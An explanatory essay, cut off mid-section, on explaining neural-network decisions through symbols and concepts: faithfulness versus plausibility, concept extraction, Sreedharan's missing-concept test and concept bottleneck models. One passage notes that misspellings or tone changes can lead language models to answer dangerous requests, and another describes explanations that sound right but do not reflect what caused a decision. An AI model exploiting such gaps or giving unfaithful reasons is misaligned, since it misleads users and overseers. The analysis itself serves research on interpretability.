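# Explaining a neural network's decisions through the symbols it has learned, and when this fails

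## What are a concept, a symbol and an explanation of a decision?

The field of explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. This was fairly easy with early systems such as MYCIN, a medical program with hand-written rules, which could list the rules that had led it to a diagnosis (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, *Symbols and Neurons*, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026). A neural network learns from examples and contains no written rules. Its designers specify how it learns, but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To get reasons in words from such a network, people have to put symbols into it or extract them from it.

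### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Take a car with two labels on its list, stop and go. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. That rule is short, but the network inside the car receives only pixels, a grid of brightness values from a dashcam, and no entry in the grid stands for "pedestrian". Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use this case, which simplifies a real driving dataset, and write the rule as logic:

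(pedestrian ∨ red light) ⇔ stop

The sign ∨ means "or", and the double arrow means that each side holds exactly when the other does. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) has an earlier version of the example with a single arrow, where a pedestrian or a red light implies stop. A car that never moved would satisfy that version but not the one with the double arrow.

The network passes the pixel values through a stack of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common version of this function turns negative sums into zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the list of activations from one layer is the input to the next. The last layer has one unit per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The weights start out random.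 During training, engineers feed in pictures along with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

An engineer can print every activation from the moment the car braked, but will get only a very long list of numbers, not a reason for braking. Stan and colleagues attribute this difficulty partly to a network's knowledge being spread across many weights, and partly to depth. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, so small changes interact in complicated ways.

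Units would be easier to interpret if each stood for one thing, and some come close. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers inspected the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many units respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gives the example of a unit that becomes active for both cat faces and car fronts. High activation in that unit doesn't show which of the two was in the picture.

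*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one proposed cause, superposition. The network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. This works if the features are sparse (few are present at any one time) and the network can tolerate some interference between them. On this account, studying single units is often a mistake, since a meaning may correspond to a combination of units. Consistent with this, Fong and colleagues found that a weighted combination of filters, the units of an image network, represented a concept better than one filter did (reported in Lee, Lanza and Wermter's 2023 survey, *From Neural Activations to Concepts*).

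### Concepts and symbols

Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, define a concept as an object, a collection of objects or an abstract idea that an intelligent agent can learn and represent. Examples are a particular hockey puck, birds and justice. A symbol is a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept. Symbols are usually words, but a team's mascot is also a symbol, and so is a souvenir that only one person associates with a holiday.

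A brain or network that uses both concepts and symbols has to encode both, and the two encodings differ. Silver and Mitchell call the activity that encodes a concept its conrep, short for concept representation, and the activity that encodes a symbol its symrep. In their example, reading the word "peach" produces activity for the string of letters and then activity for the fruit. Seeing an actual peach produces activity for the fruit, and the word may or may not follow. This difference may be why people can describe a thing in detail but not remember its name, or recognise a word but not remember what it means.

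Brain imaging gives some support to the distinction between a concept and its symbol. When people read a word, researchers can work out its length from brain activity recorded about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appears. That information is gone by 300 milliseconds, while the brain needs about 400 milliseconds to assemble the word's full meaning. The English "house" and the Portuguese "casa" also evoke nearly the same pattern, so most of the measured activity must reflect the concept rather than the letters.

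Artificial networks can keep the two apart as well. Silver and Mitchell describe one that links pictures of handwritten digits, spoken digits and a robot's drawing commands through one large shared layer. The pattern in that layer for the number two is a conrep. A separate channel of ten bits, one for each digit, carries the symbol, and switching on the right bit brings up the pattern for two in the shared layer. (They also have a larger hypothesis, that symbols describe thinking and are not what thinking consists of, but the distinction does not depend on it.)

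In the car example, the concept "pedestrian" covers the people in front of the car. The conrep is the pattern of activity the network produces when such a person is there, if it has a distinct one. Training doesn't guarantee that it does, because the correct answers are only "stop" or "go". An engineer creates a symbol by setting aside a unit and naming it "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues give sample readings from three such units for one picture: 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. They treat the readings as independent probabilities. Under the rule, the car may go only if there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, which has probability (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The probability that it should stop is therefore 0.92.

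A person can follow that calculation, which is the attraction of the approach. But the engineer chose the unit's name, while training determined what makes the unit active. Grounding is the link between a symbol in the system and the things in the world it is supposed to refer to, and naming a unit does not create that link.

### What an explanation has to do

People want explanations like "The car stopped because the light was red." To be useful, such an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision, and intelligible to the reader. It should also show what would have changed the decision.

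An explanation can be intelligible without being faithful. Suppose the car's builders add a second network that writes a sentence after every stop, and train it on sentences that human drivers wrote about similar pictures. The car stops at a crossing where the light is red and a woman is walking across, and the second network writes "the light is red". Passengers would accept this sentence because it is clear and true, yet the driving network may have reacted only to the woman. One way to find out is to edit the light out of the picture and run the network again, then restore the light and edit out the woman. If the car still stops without the light but drives on without the woman, the light did not cause the stop and the sentence was unfaithful. Such a car would run a red light at an empty crossing, and the explanation would not have warned its passengers.

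*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper gives the example of text generators that learn from human explanations, whose training is aimed at plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but wrong explanation of how the model reached it, may be worse off than a judge given no explanation. Human explanations may not be a reliable standard to copy either. Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the view that the reasons people give for their actions are often not what caused them.

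Marconato and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to catch, in which the unit named "red light" also becomes active for pedestrians, so the car stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light. The named unit did produce the decision, so checking the computation alone would not reveal the error, but the explanation still misleads the reader about what is on the road. An explanation in symbols therefore needs sound grounding as well as an accurate account of which symbols produced the decision.

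Researchers have not settled on how to test for faithfulness. They can measure plausibility by asking users, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out, but users can't tell what happened inside the network. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all tests of faithfulness for language models use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model. Editing the picture is also a proxy, because the smudge left where the woman was might change the network's decision for reasons unrelated to pedestrians.

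A faithful explanation is not much use if people can't understand it. A full printout of a network's activations and weights is completely faithful, but nobody can read it. Symbols make explanations easier to understand, but only up to a point. Stan and colleagues note that a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no tests) ten levels deep is symbolic and transparent but may still overwhelm a layperson. A complete tree of that depth has 1,024 end points.

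An explanation can also identify what would have changed the decision, usually through a counterfactual: if X had not been true, the decision would have been different. Suppose a car follows the rule that it must stop if the light is red or someone is on the crossing. If it stops at a red light on an empty road, it would have gone had the light not been red. If a woman is also on the crossing, neither cause passes the test on its own, because the car would still have stopped for the other. It would have gone only if both had been absent. "The light was red" is still a true and sufficient reason for stopping, but a passenger who relies on it to predict that the car will go when the light turns green will be wrong if the woman is still on the crossing.

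### Three routes to symbols

Stan and colleagues sort the research by when the symbols come in.

- **Extraction** happens after training. It leaves the network as it is and fits a symbolic stand-in, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, to its behaviour. For the car, this could mean running the finished network on many pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians and lights, and looking for the rule that best reproduces its answers. The result describes the network only as far as the two agree.
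- **Injection** happens during training. The usual objective is L(θ) + λL_sym(θ; C), where θ stands for the weights, L is the ordinary error on the task, L_sym measures how badly the network violates a set of symbolic conditions C, and λ sets how much that counts. One such penalty, the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the concept readings fit the right answer under the rule. With the readings above it comes to about 0.083 if the right answer is "stop" and 2.53 if it is "go". A penalty discourages violations and does not rule them out.
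- **Hybrid** systems make symbolic reasoning part of the decision itself. The car that turns pixels into readings, and readings into "stop" by way of the rule, is a hybrid. So are concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and decide from those predictions alone.

The review covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025.

| Route | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023–June 2025 | Total | Share |
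|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 7 | 37 | 35 | 79 | 29% |
| Injection | 11 | 18 | 42 | 71 | 26% |
| Hybrid | 8 | 46 | 69 | 123 | 45% |

Extraction has levelled off while the other two have kept growing, which Stan and colleagues read as a shift from explaining opaque networks afterwards to building explainable ones. They are probably right about the direction, but the percentages are rough because the table describes a sample. The search began with about 50,000 records and kept only those from selective journals and conferences. Software then picked 535 representative papers out of 3,749, using a score that gave variety slightly more weight than typicality. Of these, 262 met the criteria, and experts added 11 more during peer review. An earlier review by Ciatto and colleagues, which did not count hybrids, found 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods, almost the same ratio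 as in the table.

Few studies in this work involve human subjects. This is a serious gap because intelligibility depends on the reader, and without testing it on readers, the claim that a rule or a tree is easy to understand rests only on its form. Some of the existing evidence is discouraging. Stan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, in which people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

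## What separates an explainable decision from an unexplainable one when no symbols were used?

Most classifiers have no unit named "pedestrian" and no rule to apply. A car controlled by one turns pixels into "stop" in one long calculation, yet a passenger may still be right to say that it stopped for the woman on the crossing. Human drivers can also brake before any word comes to mind and give a true reason afterwards. Whether a decision made without words can have a reason that words express depends partly on what symbols do in a thinking system.

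### Symbols as descriptions of thought

Silver and Mitchell propose that symbols are first of all tools for communication. One agent uses them to pass knowledge to another, which spares the second agent the effort and danger of learning it firsthand. An agent also uses them on itself, to describe, justify and steer the activity in its own network. On this hypothesis the activity does the thinking. Symbols matter because they let the agent explain that thinking, and because they constrain what it infers and learns. Young children fit the picture fairly well: they can ask for an apple by waving or smacking their lips before they know the word, so they seem able to do simple reasoning with a conrep and no shared symbol. (They may have some private symbol for apples by then. Silver and Mitchell leave that open.)

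The proposed architecture has four parts. One handles sensing and movement, and another sets goals and directs attention. The other two, System 1 and System 2, are attractor networks, whose activity changes until it settles into a stable pattern. System 1 settles into a conrep and System 2 into a symrep, and each sends input to the other. Their names come from Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In the peach example, System 1 settles first when the agent sees the fruit, and System 2 settles first when it reads the word.

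Both systems can reason. When someone with two marbles receives three more, System 1 could overlay its patterns for two and three marbles to arrive at the pattern for five, while System 2 recalls that 2 + 3 = 5. The two can run at the same time, and a disagreement between them could prompt a correction. Other problems can be solved by only one system. Nobody can intuit the answer to 1,539 × 20, so it has to be worked out with symbols. But most people can imagine how peanut butter would taste on a peach without being able to describe it in words. People also seem to judge how hard to brake to avoid a pedestrian without using symbols.

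Silver and Mitchell suggest that System 2 can explain a decision System 1 made alone by replaying the steps by which System 1 settled and describing some of them. They think people do this when they explain how they hit a ball so well. For the explanation to be accurate, the replay has to match what happened the first time, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that it will. The reasons that language models write out are open to the same doubt. The architecture is also only a proposal. The digit network with the shared layer shows that a symrep can call up a conrep, which is one of the parts the architecture needs, but that network doesn't explain any decisions.

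### What symbols do during training

The claim that symbols steer learning has been tested to some extent. In *Learning Arithmetic from Handwritten Images with the Aid of Symbols* (2021), Silver and Galila trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry their activity forward from each item to the next. Each network received images of two handwritten digits, an operator and an equals sign, and was trained to output the answer. For some training examples, it was also trained to output a symbol for each digit as it processed that digit. The networks trained on only 80 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. During testing, they received only the images.

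Accuracy on familiar pairs rose steadily as the share of training examples with symbols went from none to all. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed below 5% throughout, because the networks had memorized answers instead of learning arithmetic.

In a second experiment, Silver and Galila used only addition, replaced the handwriting with clean codes, and compared two ways of writing the output symbols. A one-hot code switches on a single position for each digit, so the code for 5 is no closer to 6 than to 9. A thermometer code switches on as many positions as the digit's value. Both networks were perfect on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs the one-hot network scored 5% and the thermometer network 90%. Several units in the thermometer network changed sharply when a sum required carrying a one.

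That is a striking gap, but the 90% is probably better evidence for the value of a good concept representation than for the value of a name. The experiment compared two codes, had no condition without symbols, and changed the code for the answers along with the code for the digits. A thermometer code is also hardly an arbitrary mark, since five lit positions display the quantity five. In their later chapter, Silver and Mitchell describe training on it as training the network towards a particular conrep.

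In the four unseen sums that Silver and Galila examined closely, the one-hot network identified both digits correctly but got every sum wrong, so its symbols explained very little of what it did next. In a 2020 thesis summarised by Silver and Mitchell, Hiltz trained an image network to locate features such as ears and tails as well as whole objects, which made it better at classifying the objects. But that network outputs the features alongside the label, not as a step towards it, so a correct "tail" next to a correct "animal" doesn't show that the tail had any part in the decision.

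### Three cars at a red light

Imagine three cars that stop at the same red light.

The first is the hybrid, which assigns 0.9 to red light and 0.2 to pedestrian, then applies the rule. An engineer can check the reason "the light was red" by setting the red-light value to zero. The probability that the car should stop then falls from 0.92 to 0.2, and it drives on. The explanation can cite the red-light symbol because the decision used it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. The network arrived at the 0.9 without using symbols, so that value needs a separate explanation. They also note that the rule has to be present when the system runs. If engineers use it only as a penalty during training, the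 car may well behave as the rule requires, but no rule is operating at the crossing that anyone could inspect.

The second car goes straight from pixels to "stop". Suppose that training left a distinct pattern in one of its layers for red lights. An engineer can look for it by collecting pictures with and without red lights and training a small classifier to tell them apart from that layer's activations. A network can carry information that it doesn't use, so she then erases the pattern to see whether the car still stops. If it drives on, "the light was red" is a true reason for the stop, even though the car had only the concept of a red light and no symbol for it.

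In the third car, the engineer finds that the decision depended on some mixture of texture and contrast that happened to accompany stops in the training pictures. She can mark the pixels involved and collect other pictures that set the pattern off. But no word on her list, and no combination of words, picks out those pictures and leaves out the rest. This is a vocabulary gap. (Whether people could learn a new word for the pattern is a separate question.)

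No single source compares these cars. The difference between the first two follows from Silver and Mitchell's distinction between symreps and conreps, and their example of peanut butter on a peach is a human case similar to the third. Treating the third as a shortage of vocabulary comes from Sreedharan, Kambhampati and their colleagues.

The second and third cars may work the same way. If the engineer adds a word that fits to the list, the third car's decision becomes explainable even though the network's weights haven't changed. Whether a decision is explainable therefore depends on the vocabulary and on who understands it. Explainability also comes in degrees, because a word may fit most of the pictures but not all.

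### Why people need symbols either way

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that AI needs a symbolic interface because it has to deal with people. They take no position on whether it also needs symbols internally to reach human-level intelligence. They compare symbols to emotions, which may not be essential to intelligence but which people can't turn off.

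Kambhampati and colleagues argue that without shared symbols, people would have to either learn the machine's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images, videos and recordings of movement. They consider learning the machine's representations a poor way to design our own future. They think exchanging raw data would be intolerably hard work for people, and that the same burden may be why humans evolved language. They conclude that an AI system should be able to build a symbolic description of its decisions in words its users already have, and to take advice in those words too.

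Symbols that the machine invents for its own efficiency won't explain its decisions to people, since there is little reason to expect them to match human symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues add that splitting a machine into a System 1 and a System 2 doesn't solve this. That seems right, so Silver and Mitchell's architecture can explain its decisions to people only if its System 2 learns its symbols from them.

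How much the interface matters depends on the task. People have explicit knowledge of a task if they can state how to do it, and tacit knowledge if they can do it but can't say how, as with recognising a face. For a tacit task, raw data may be good enough. For example, a person can watch two clips of a robot walking and pick the better one. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, comparing clips could in theory convey preferences about explicit tasks too, but it would be extremely cumbersome. An example would be using pairs of clips to teach a car the opening hours of a bus lane.

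For many tacit tasks, nobody needs reasons in words. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2024) say in *Explaining Explaining* that it would be pointless to ask a robot exactly how it keeps its balance on uneven ground. Driving involves both rules and tacit skill. A passenger can reasonably expect a reason for stopping at a red light, because the highway code covers it. The exact pressure on the brake pedal is a matter of skill, which human drivers can't explain in words either. The boundary isn't sharp. Basketball is mostly tacit, but players have terms such as "pick and roll" because they need to talk about it.

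### A test for missing words

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built an interface of this kind for agents that carry out plans. The agent has an internal model of its task that the user can't read, perhaps a neural network or a simulator. Given a state and an action, the model returns a cost and either the next state or a failure. The method runs the model without inspecting its internals.

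The user asks why the agent didn't follow a different plan, called the foil. In an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent plans to jump over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system looks for an answer as follows.

1. The user supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "next to the skull", with examples of states where each one holds and where it doesn't. A classifier learns to detect each concept in the agent's states.
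2. The system runs the foil in the agent's model and finds the first action that fails.
3. It lists every concept that is absent from the state where the failure happened. Each is a candidate for the missing precondition, meaning a condition that must hold for the action to work.
4. It samples other states by taking random walks from states in the plan or the foil. Whenever the action works in a sampled state, the system strikes off every candidate that is absent there, because the action evidently didn't need it.
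5. It offers a surviving candidate as the explanation. In the game, the answer is that moving left failed because "skull not on left" was false. If no candidate survives, the system reports that its list of concepts is incomplete.

The last step gives "unexplainable" a testable meaning. Suppose a car stops on a wet evening for a cyclist, the user asks why it didn't drive on, and the vocabulary contains only "no pedestrian", "no red light" and "dry road". The first two were true when the car stopped, so "dry road" is the only candidate for the missing condition. The system then samples a case where driving on worked on a wet road, which rules out "dry road" too. Something outside the vocabulary must have made the difference. If the user adds "no cyclist", that concept is absent from the failed state and present whenever driving on works, so it remains a possible explanation.

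The result is a local symbolic model that covers only the states near the plan and the foil, and only the part of the task the question concerns.

A foil that works but costs too much needs a different search. For an action a and a set of concepts, the system estimates the lowest cost of a in any state where those concepts hold:

C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = min { C(s, a) : c₁, …, c_k all hold in s }

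At each step of the foil, the system looks for concepts that imply a minimum cost for that step. These minimums must add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan. The system begins with one concept per step and allows more if needed. In a modified version of the game, the agent could attack the skull instead of jumping, and the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. If the full vocabulary can't produce a high enough total, the system again reports that concepts are missing.

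Classifiers make mistakes, so the version that Sreedharan and colleagues tested assigns probabilities to candidates instead of striking them off at once. Let q be the probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the share of all states in which it holds. If the classifiers are perfect, then after one success with the concept present the probability becomes

q / (q + p(1 − q))

Starting from 0.5, q rises to 0.91 for a concept that holds in 10% of states, but only to 0.51 for one that holds in 95%. A common concept will usually be present when an action works, whether or not the action needs it.

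### How well the method worked

Sreedharan and colleagues tried four foils in *Montezuma's Revenge* and several more in variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing. The researchers wrote the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, but for Sokoban they asked graduate students who didn't know the research to play and describe what seemed relevant. They used 18 of these concepts for one variant and 32 for another. The classifiers averaged more than 99% accuracy. The search found the correct explanation in every case, although the confidence ranged from about 0.5 for common concepts to nearly 1 for the costs in Sokoban.

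The vocabulary contained the necessary concept in all of these experiments, so they show that the method can find an explanation when one is available, but not how reliably it detects that a word is missing. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the simpler version sometimes eliminated the correct concept because a classifier had failed to detect it, which left an empty list. An empty list can therefore mean either that a word is missing or that the classifier for an existing word is poor.

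The opposite error is also possible. If all the sampled roads where the car could keep driving happened to be dry, the system would keep "dry road" and give it as the reason. Wider sampling would help, but it would make the model less local.

The test also needs limits on what counts as a concept. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that some symbolic model fits any finite set of states and actions, simply by giving each state its own concept. If such concepts were allowed, every decision would be explainable, but the explanations could be as uninformative as "the car stopped because it was in state 48,113". Adding combinations of existing concepts is more reasonable, and the method allows it, though the experiments added only negations.

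The user studies involved 100 students. In the first, participants chose between the system's explanation, which used concepts, and a shorter one that only identified the failed action or listed the costs. For failed actions, 19 of 20 preferred the system's explanation. For costs, the figure is 16 of 20 in the paper's main results but 14 in its appendix. The difference matters because, if participants chose at random, 14 or more of 20 would prefer the system's explanation about 6% of the time. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5.

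The second study measured understanding. Students played the Sokoban variant with the switch, and whenever they broke its hidden rule, they saw either the missing precondition or a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas an AI player would attend to. The 23 who saw the precondition finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw the map. The map highlighted the switch, but apparently people couldn't tell what about it mattered.

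This gives Kambhampati and colleagues some evidence for their claim that raw data takes a lot of work to interpret. But the task was explicit, and the explanation in concepts simply stated the rule players needed. The researchers also discarded 12 of 60 responses because participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation, which may have affected the comparison.

### What a symbolic account describes

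The explanation that a skull was in the way describes the task as the agent's model represents it, not how the agent came up with its plan. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its model, and warn that if it doesn't, the explanation could create undeserved trust in the agent. Even then, they see a use for such explanations when a person and a machine are working out together which of two plans is better and it doesn't matter where the plans came from.

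Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, approach the same distinction through neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. A computational-level account describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. An algorithmic-level account describes the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. A third level covers the physical parts. Marr's example was bird flight, which one can explain through aerodynamics and lift or through feathers, muscles and bones.

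Griffiths and colleagues write about the human mind. People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences they have never heard and learn from few examples, and researchers long took these abilities as signs that the mind uses symbols. Neural networks now show similar abilities. For example, about 67% of the sentences the language model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. So behaviour that fits a symbolic system is weak evidence that its mechanism is symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues still regard symbolic accounts as useful at the computational level, partly because the networks they discuss learned from material produced by symbolic systems, such as language, code and mathematics.

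If the second and third cars both stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, the driving rule correctly describes what each of them computes. Passengers can use it to predict what the cars will do and to see what would have changed a decision. But the rule fits both cars equally well, so it can't show that either has a representation of red lights. Showing that requires intervening inside the network, for example by erasing a pattern.

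The difference matters in practice when a network departs from the rule it approximates. Griffiths and colleagues mention that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead language models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. A rule such as "the model refuses dangerous requests" describes the behaviour well when requests are written in the usual way, but it doesn't help explain why a misspelling can lead the model to answer one.

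Some networks contain machinery that resembles symbol processing. Researchers have traced how a language model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect that one name appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. This explanation is at the algorithmic level, and it makes sense in words even though nobody gave the network those steps. But Griffiths and colleagues note that the circuit breaks down after small changes in syntax that would hardly trouble a human reader, so an explanation that is correct for one sentence may be wrong for another.

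## How can a network be trained to decide through named concepts?

Before training a network, engineers can choose which concepts it must use, instead of searching the finished network for a "red light" pattern. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older method for this and gave it its current name. The first part of the network, the detector, turns the input into one score for each named concept. The second part, the head, receives only those scores and turns them into a label. The scores are the bottleneck, since everything that affects the decision has to pass through them.

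A detector g maps an input x to a list of k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and a head f maps the scores to a label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Engineers can convert almost any network to this form by resizing one layer to k units, one per concept, and adding a training penalty that grows as each unit's score moves away from the concept's true value. Each training example therefore needs a label and k concept annotations, but the trained network needs only the input.

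Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, with ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

### Three ways to train the two parts

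In independent training, the detector learns to predict concepts from inputs while the head learns to predict labels from the true concepts. The two parts first meet when the finished system runs. In sequential training, the detector learns first and the head then learns from the detector's own scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

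Here L_Y is the error on the label, L_Cⱼ is the error on concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. With λ near zero, the model is an ordinary classifier whose units needn't match their names. Using a very large λ is equivalent to sequential training.

Suppose the car's detector tends to give only 0.4 to pedestrians in heavy rain. An independently trained head learned from only zeros and ones, so it may treat 0.4 as closer to "nobody there". A sequentially trained head can learn that 0.4 often means a person. Joint training can also change what the detector's scores respond to, if that helps the car stop at the right times. This can make the decisions more accurate, but it can also make a unit respond to something other than the concept it is named after.

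### Correcting a concept

Because the head receives only the concept scores, a person can change one of them and run the head again. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that score to zero and get a new grade. She can also make the change to test whether the grade depended on the spur. Neither works in a network that outputs concepts alongside its label, because changing those concepts has no effect on the label.

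Koh and colleagues used software in place of the radiologist to supply the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model was the most accurate, as expected, since its head had learned from true concepts. But when joint training gave the concepts too little weight, corrections made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

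Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain how this can happen. The head learns what a score means from the detector's scores. If the "curved beak" unit really responds to the general look of a species, the head uses its score as evidence of the species. Someone who looks at the beak and corrects the score then changes something other than what they intended.

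Real users are also less thorough than software. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. One group sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and the other told apart two species of sparrow. The model used six concepts and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw. Participants' own accuracy was as follows:

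| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were small enough to be due to chance. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Among the sparrow participants who changed concepts, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone, though these people may have been more motivated. Corrections didn't improve accuracy on the emails, perhaps because concepts such as "time pressure" are matters of judgement. People mostly changed concepts that were wrong. In the sparrow study, they altered 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones.

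People also change concepts that are already correct, to see what happens. In the 2025 paper *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, nearly 75% of the changes laypeople made to accurate models were of this kind.

Correcting only some of the concepts can increase a model's error if it has a side channel, meaning extra unnamed units that give the head information the concepts lack. The head learns to use the concepts and the side channel together, but correcting a concept doesn't change the side channel. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained such models on the birds with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Some of the models had been trained to do well once every concept was correct, but in 91% of the orders their average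 error still rose above its starting level at some point.

The remedy was to sample partly corrected states during training and penalise the model whenever one more correction increased its error. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51% and cut the average worst increase in error by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were already small, but a user who corrects two concepts out of 50 cannot tell whether those two corrections have helped.

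### What it costs in accuracy

The original results showed no loss of accuracy on knees and a modest one on birds.

| Training | Knees: typical error in grades | Birds: share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Concept models sometimes did better than ordinary networks. On knee X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The ordinary network then got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. The background was a poorer clue to an attribute than to a species, because each attribute had appeared in many species and so against many backgrounds.

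Deciding through concepts can make a network less accurate, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the underlying image network. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared concept models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the same image network without concepts. Both sorted photographs into 100 categories from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With ResNet, an older image network, the probe scored 91.3% and the concept models between 85.6% and 90.1%. With the newer Perception Encoder, the probe scored 96.6% and the best concept model 96.1%. The gap can be wider on harder tasks. When recognising 365 kinds of place with ResNet, the probe scored 47.3% and the concept model 35.4%.

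On the full ImageNet collection, Tapli and colleagues reached 81.6% accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 81.7%, which rose to 87.1% after moderately boosting the concepts labeled as present. On birds, the same kind of boost raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. It fixed 61% of the errors but made 10% of the correct predictions wrong.

The bird figures are usually read with too little caution. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the attributes that an annotator had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified only 37.5% of the species. Concept models routinely score above 70%, even though they have to estimate the attributes.

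Part of the explanation is how Koh and colleagues cleaned up the annotations. They gave every photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of it had, so a bird seen from behind may still be labelled as having a striped breast. These labels match the record for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. They also let a network get every concept right by recognising the species and assigning its usual attributes, without checking for any of them in the photograph.

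The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and graded scores can preserve visual detail that a yes or no loses. But some of the remaining accuracy comes from leakage, which is information in a score beyond what its name covers. When Saralajew and colleagues computed each score from small patches of the photograph and trained the detector on concepts alone, accuracy was 43%. Deciding through bird attributes that a person could check in the picture therefore probably lowers accuracy by much more than the original 2.4 points.

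### Turning the head into logic

A head can be hard to follow even when its inputs are named concepts. The head for knees, for example, was a small three-layer network. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) introduces a head that yields a logical formula. This head is part of a family called logic explained networks and has a separate first layer for each label.

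The car could use a very small head that adds 6 × pedestrian, 6 × red light and −0.5 × green light, subtracts 3, and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The car stops if the final value is at least 0.5. This gives the following formula.

1. **Measure each concept's weight.** For each concept j, the method adds up the sizes of the weights leading out of it, which gives γⱼ. In the car these are 6, 6 and 0.5.
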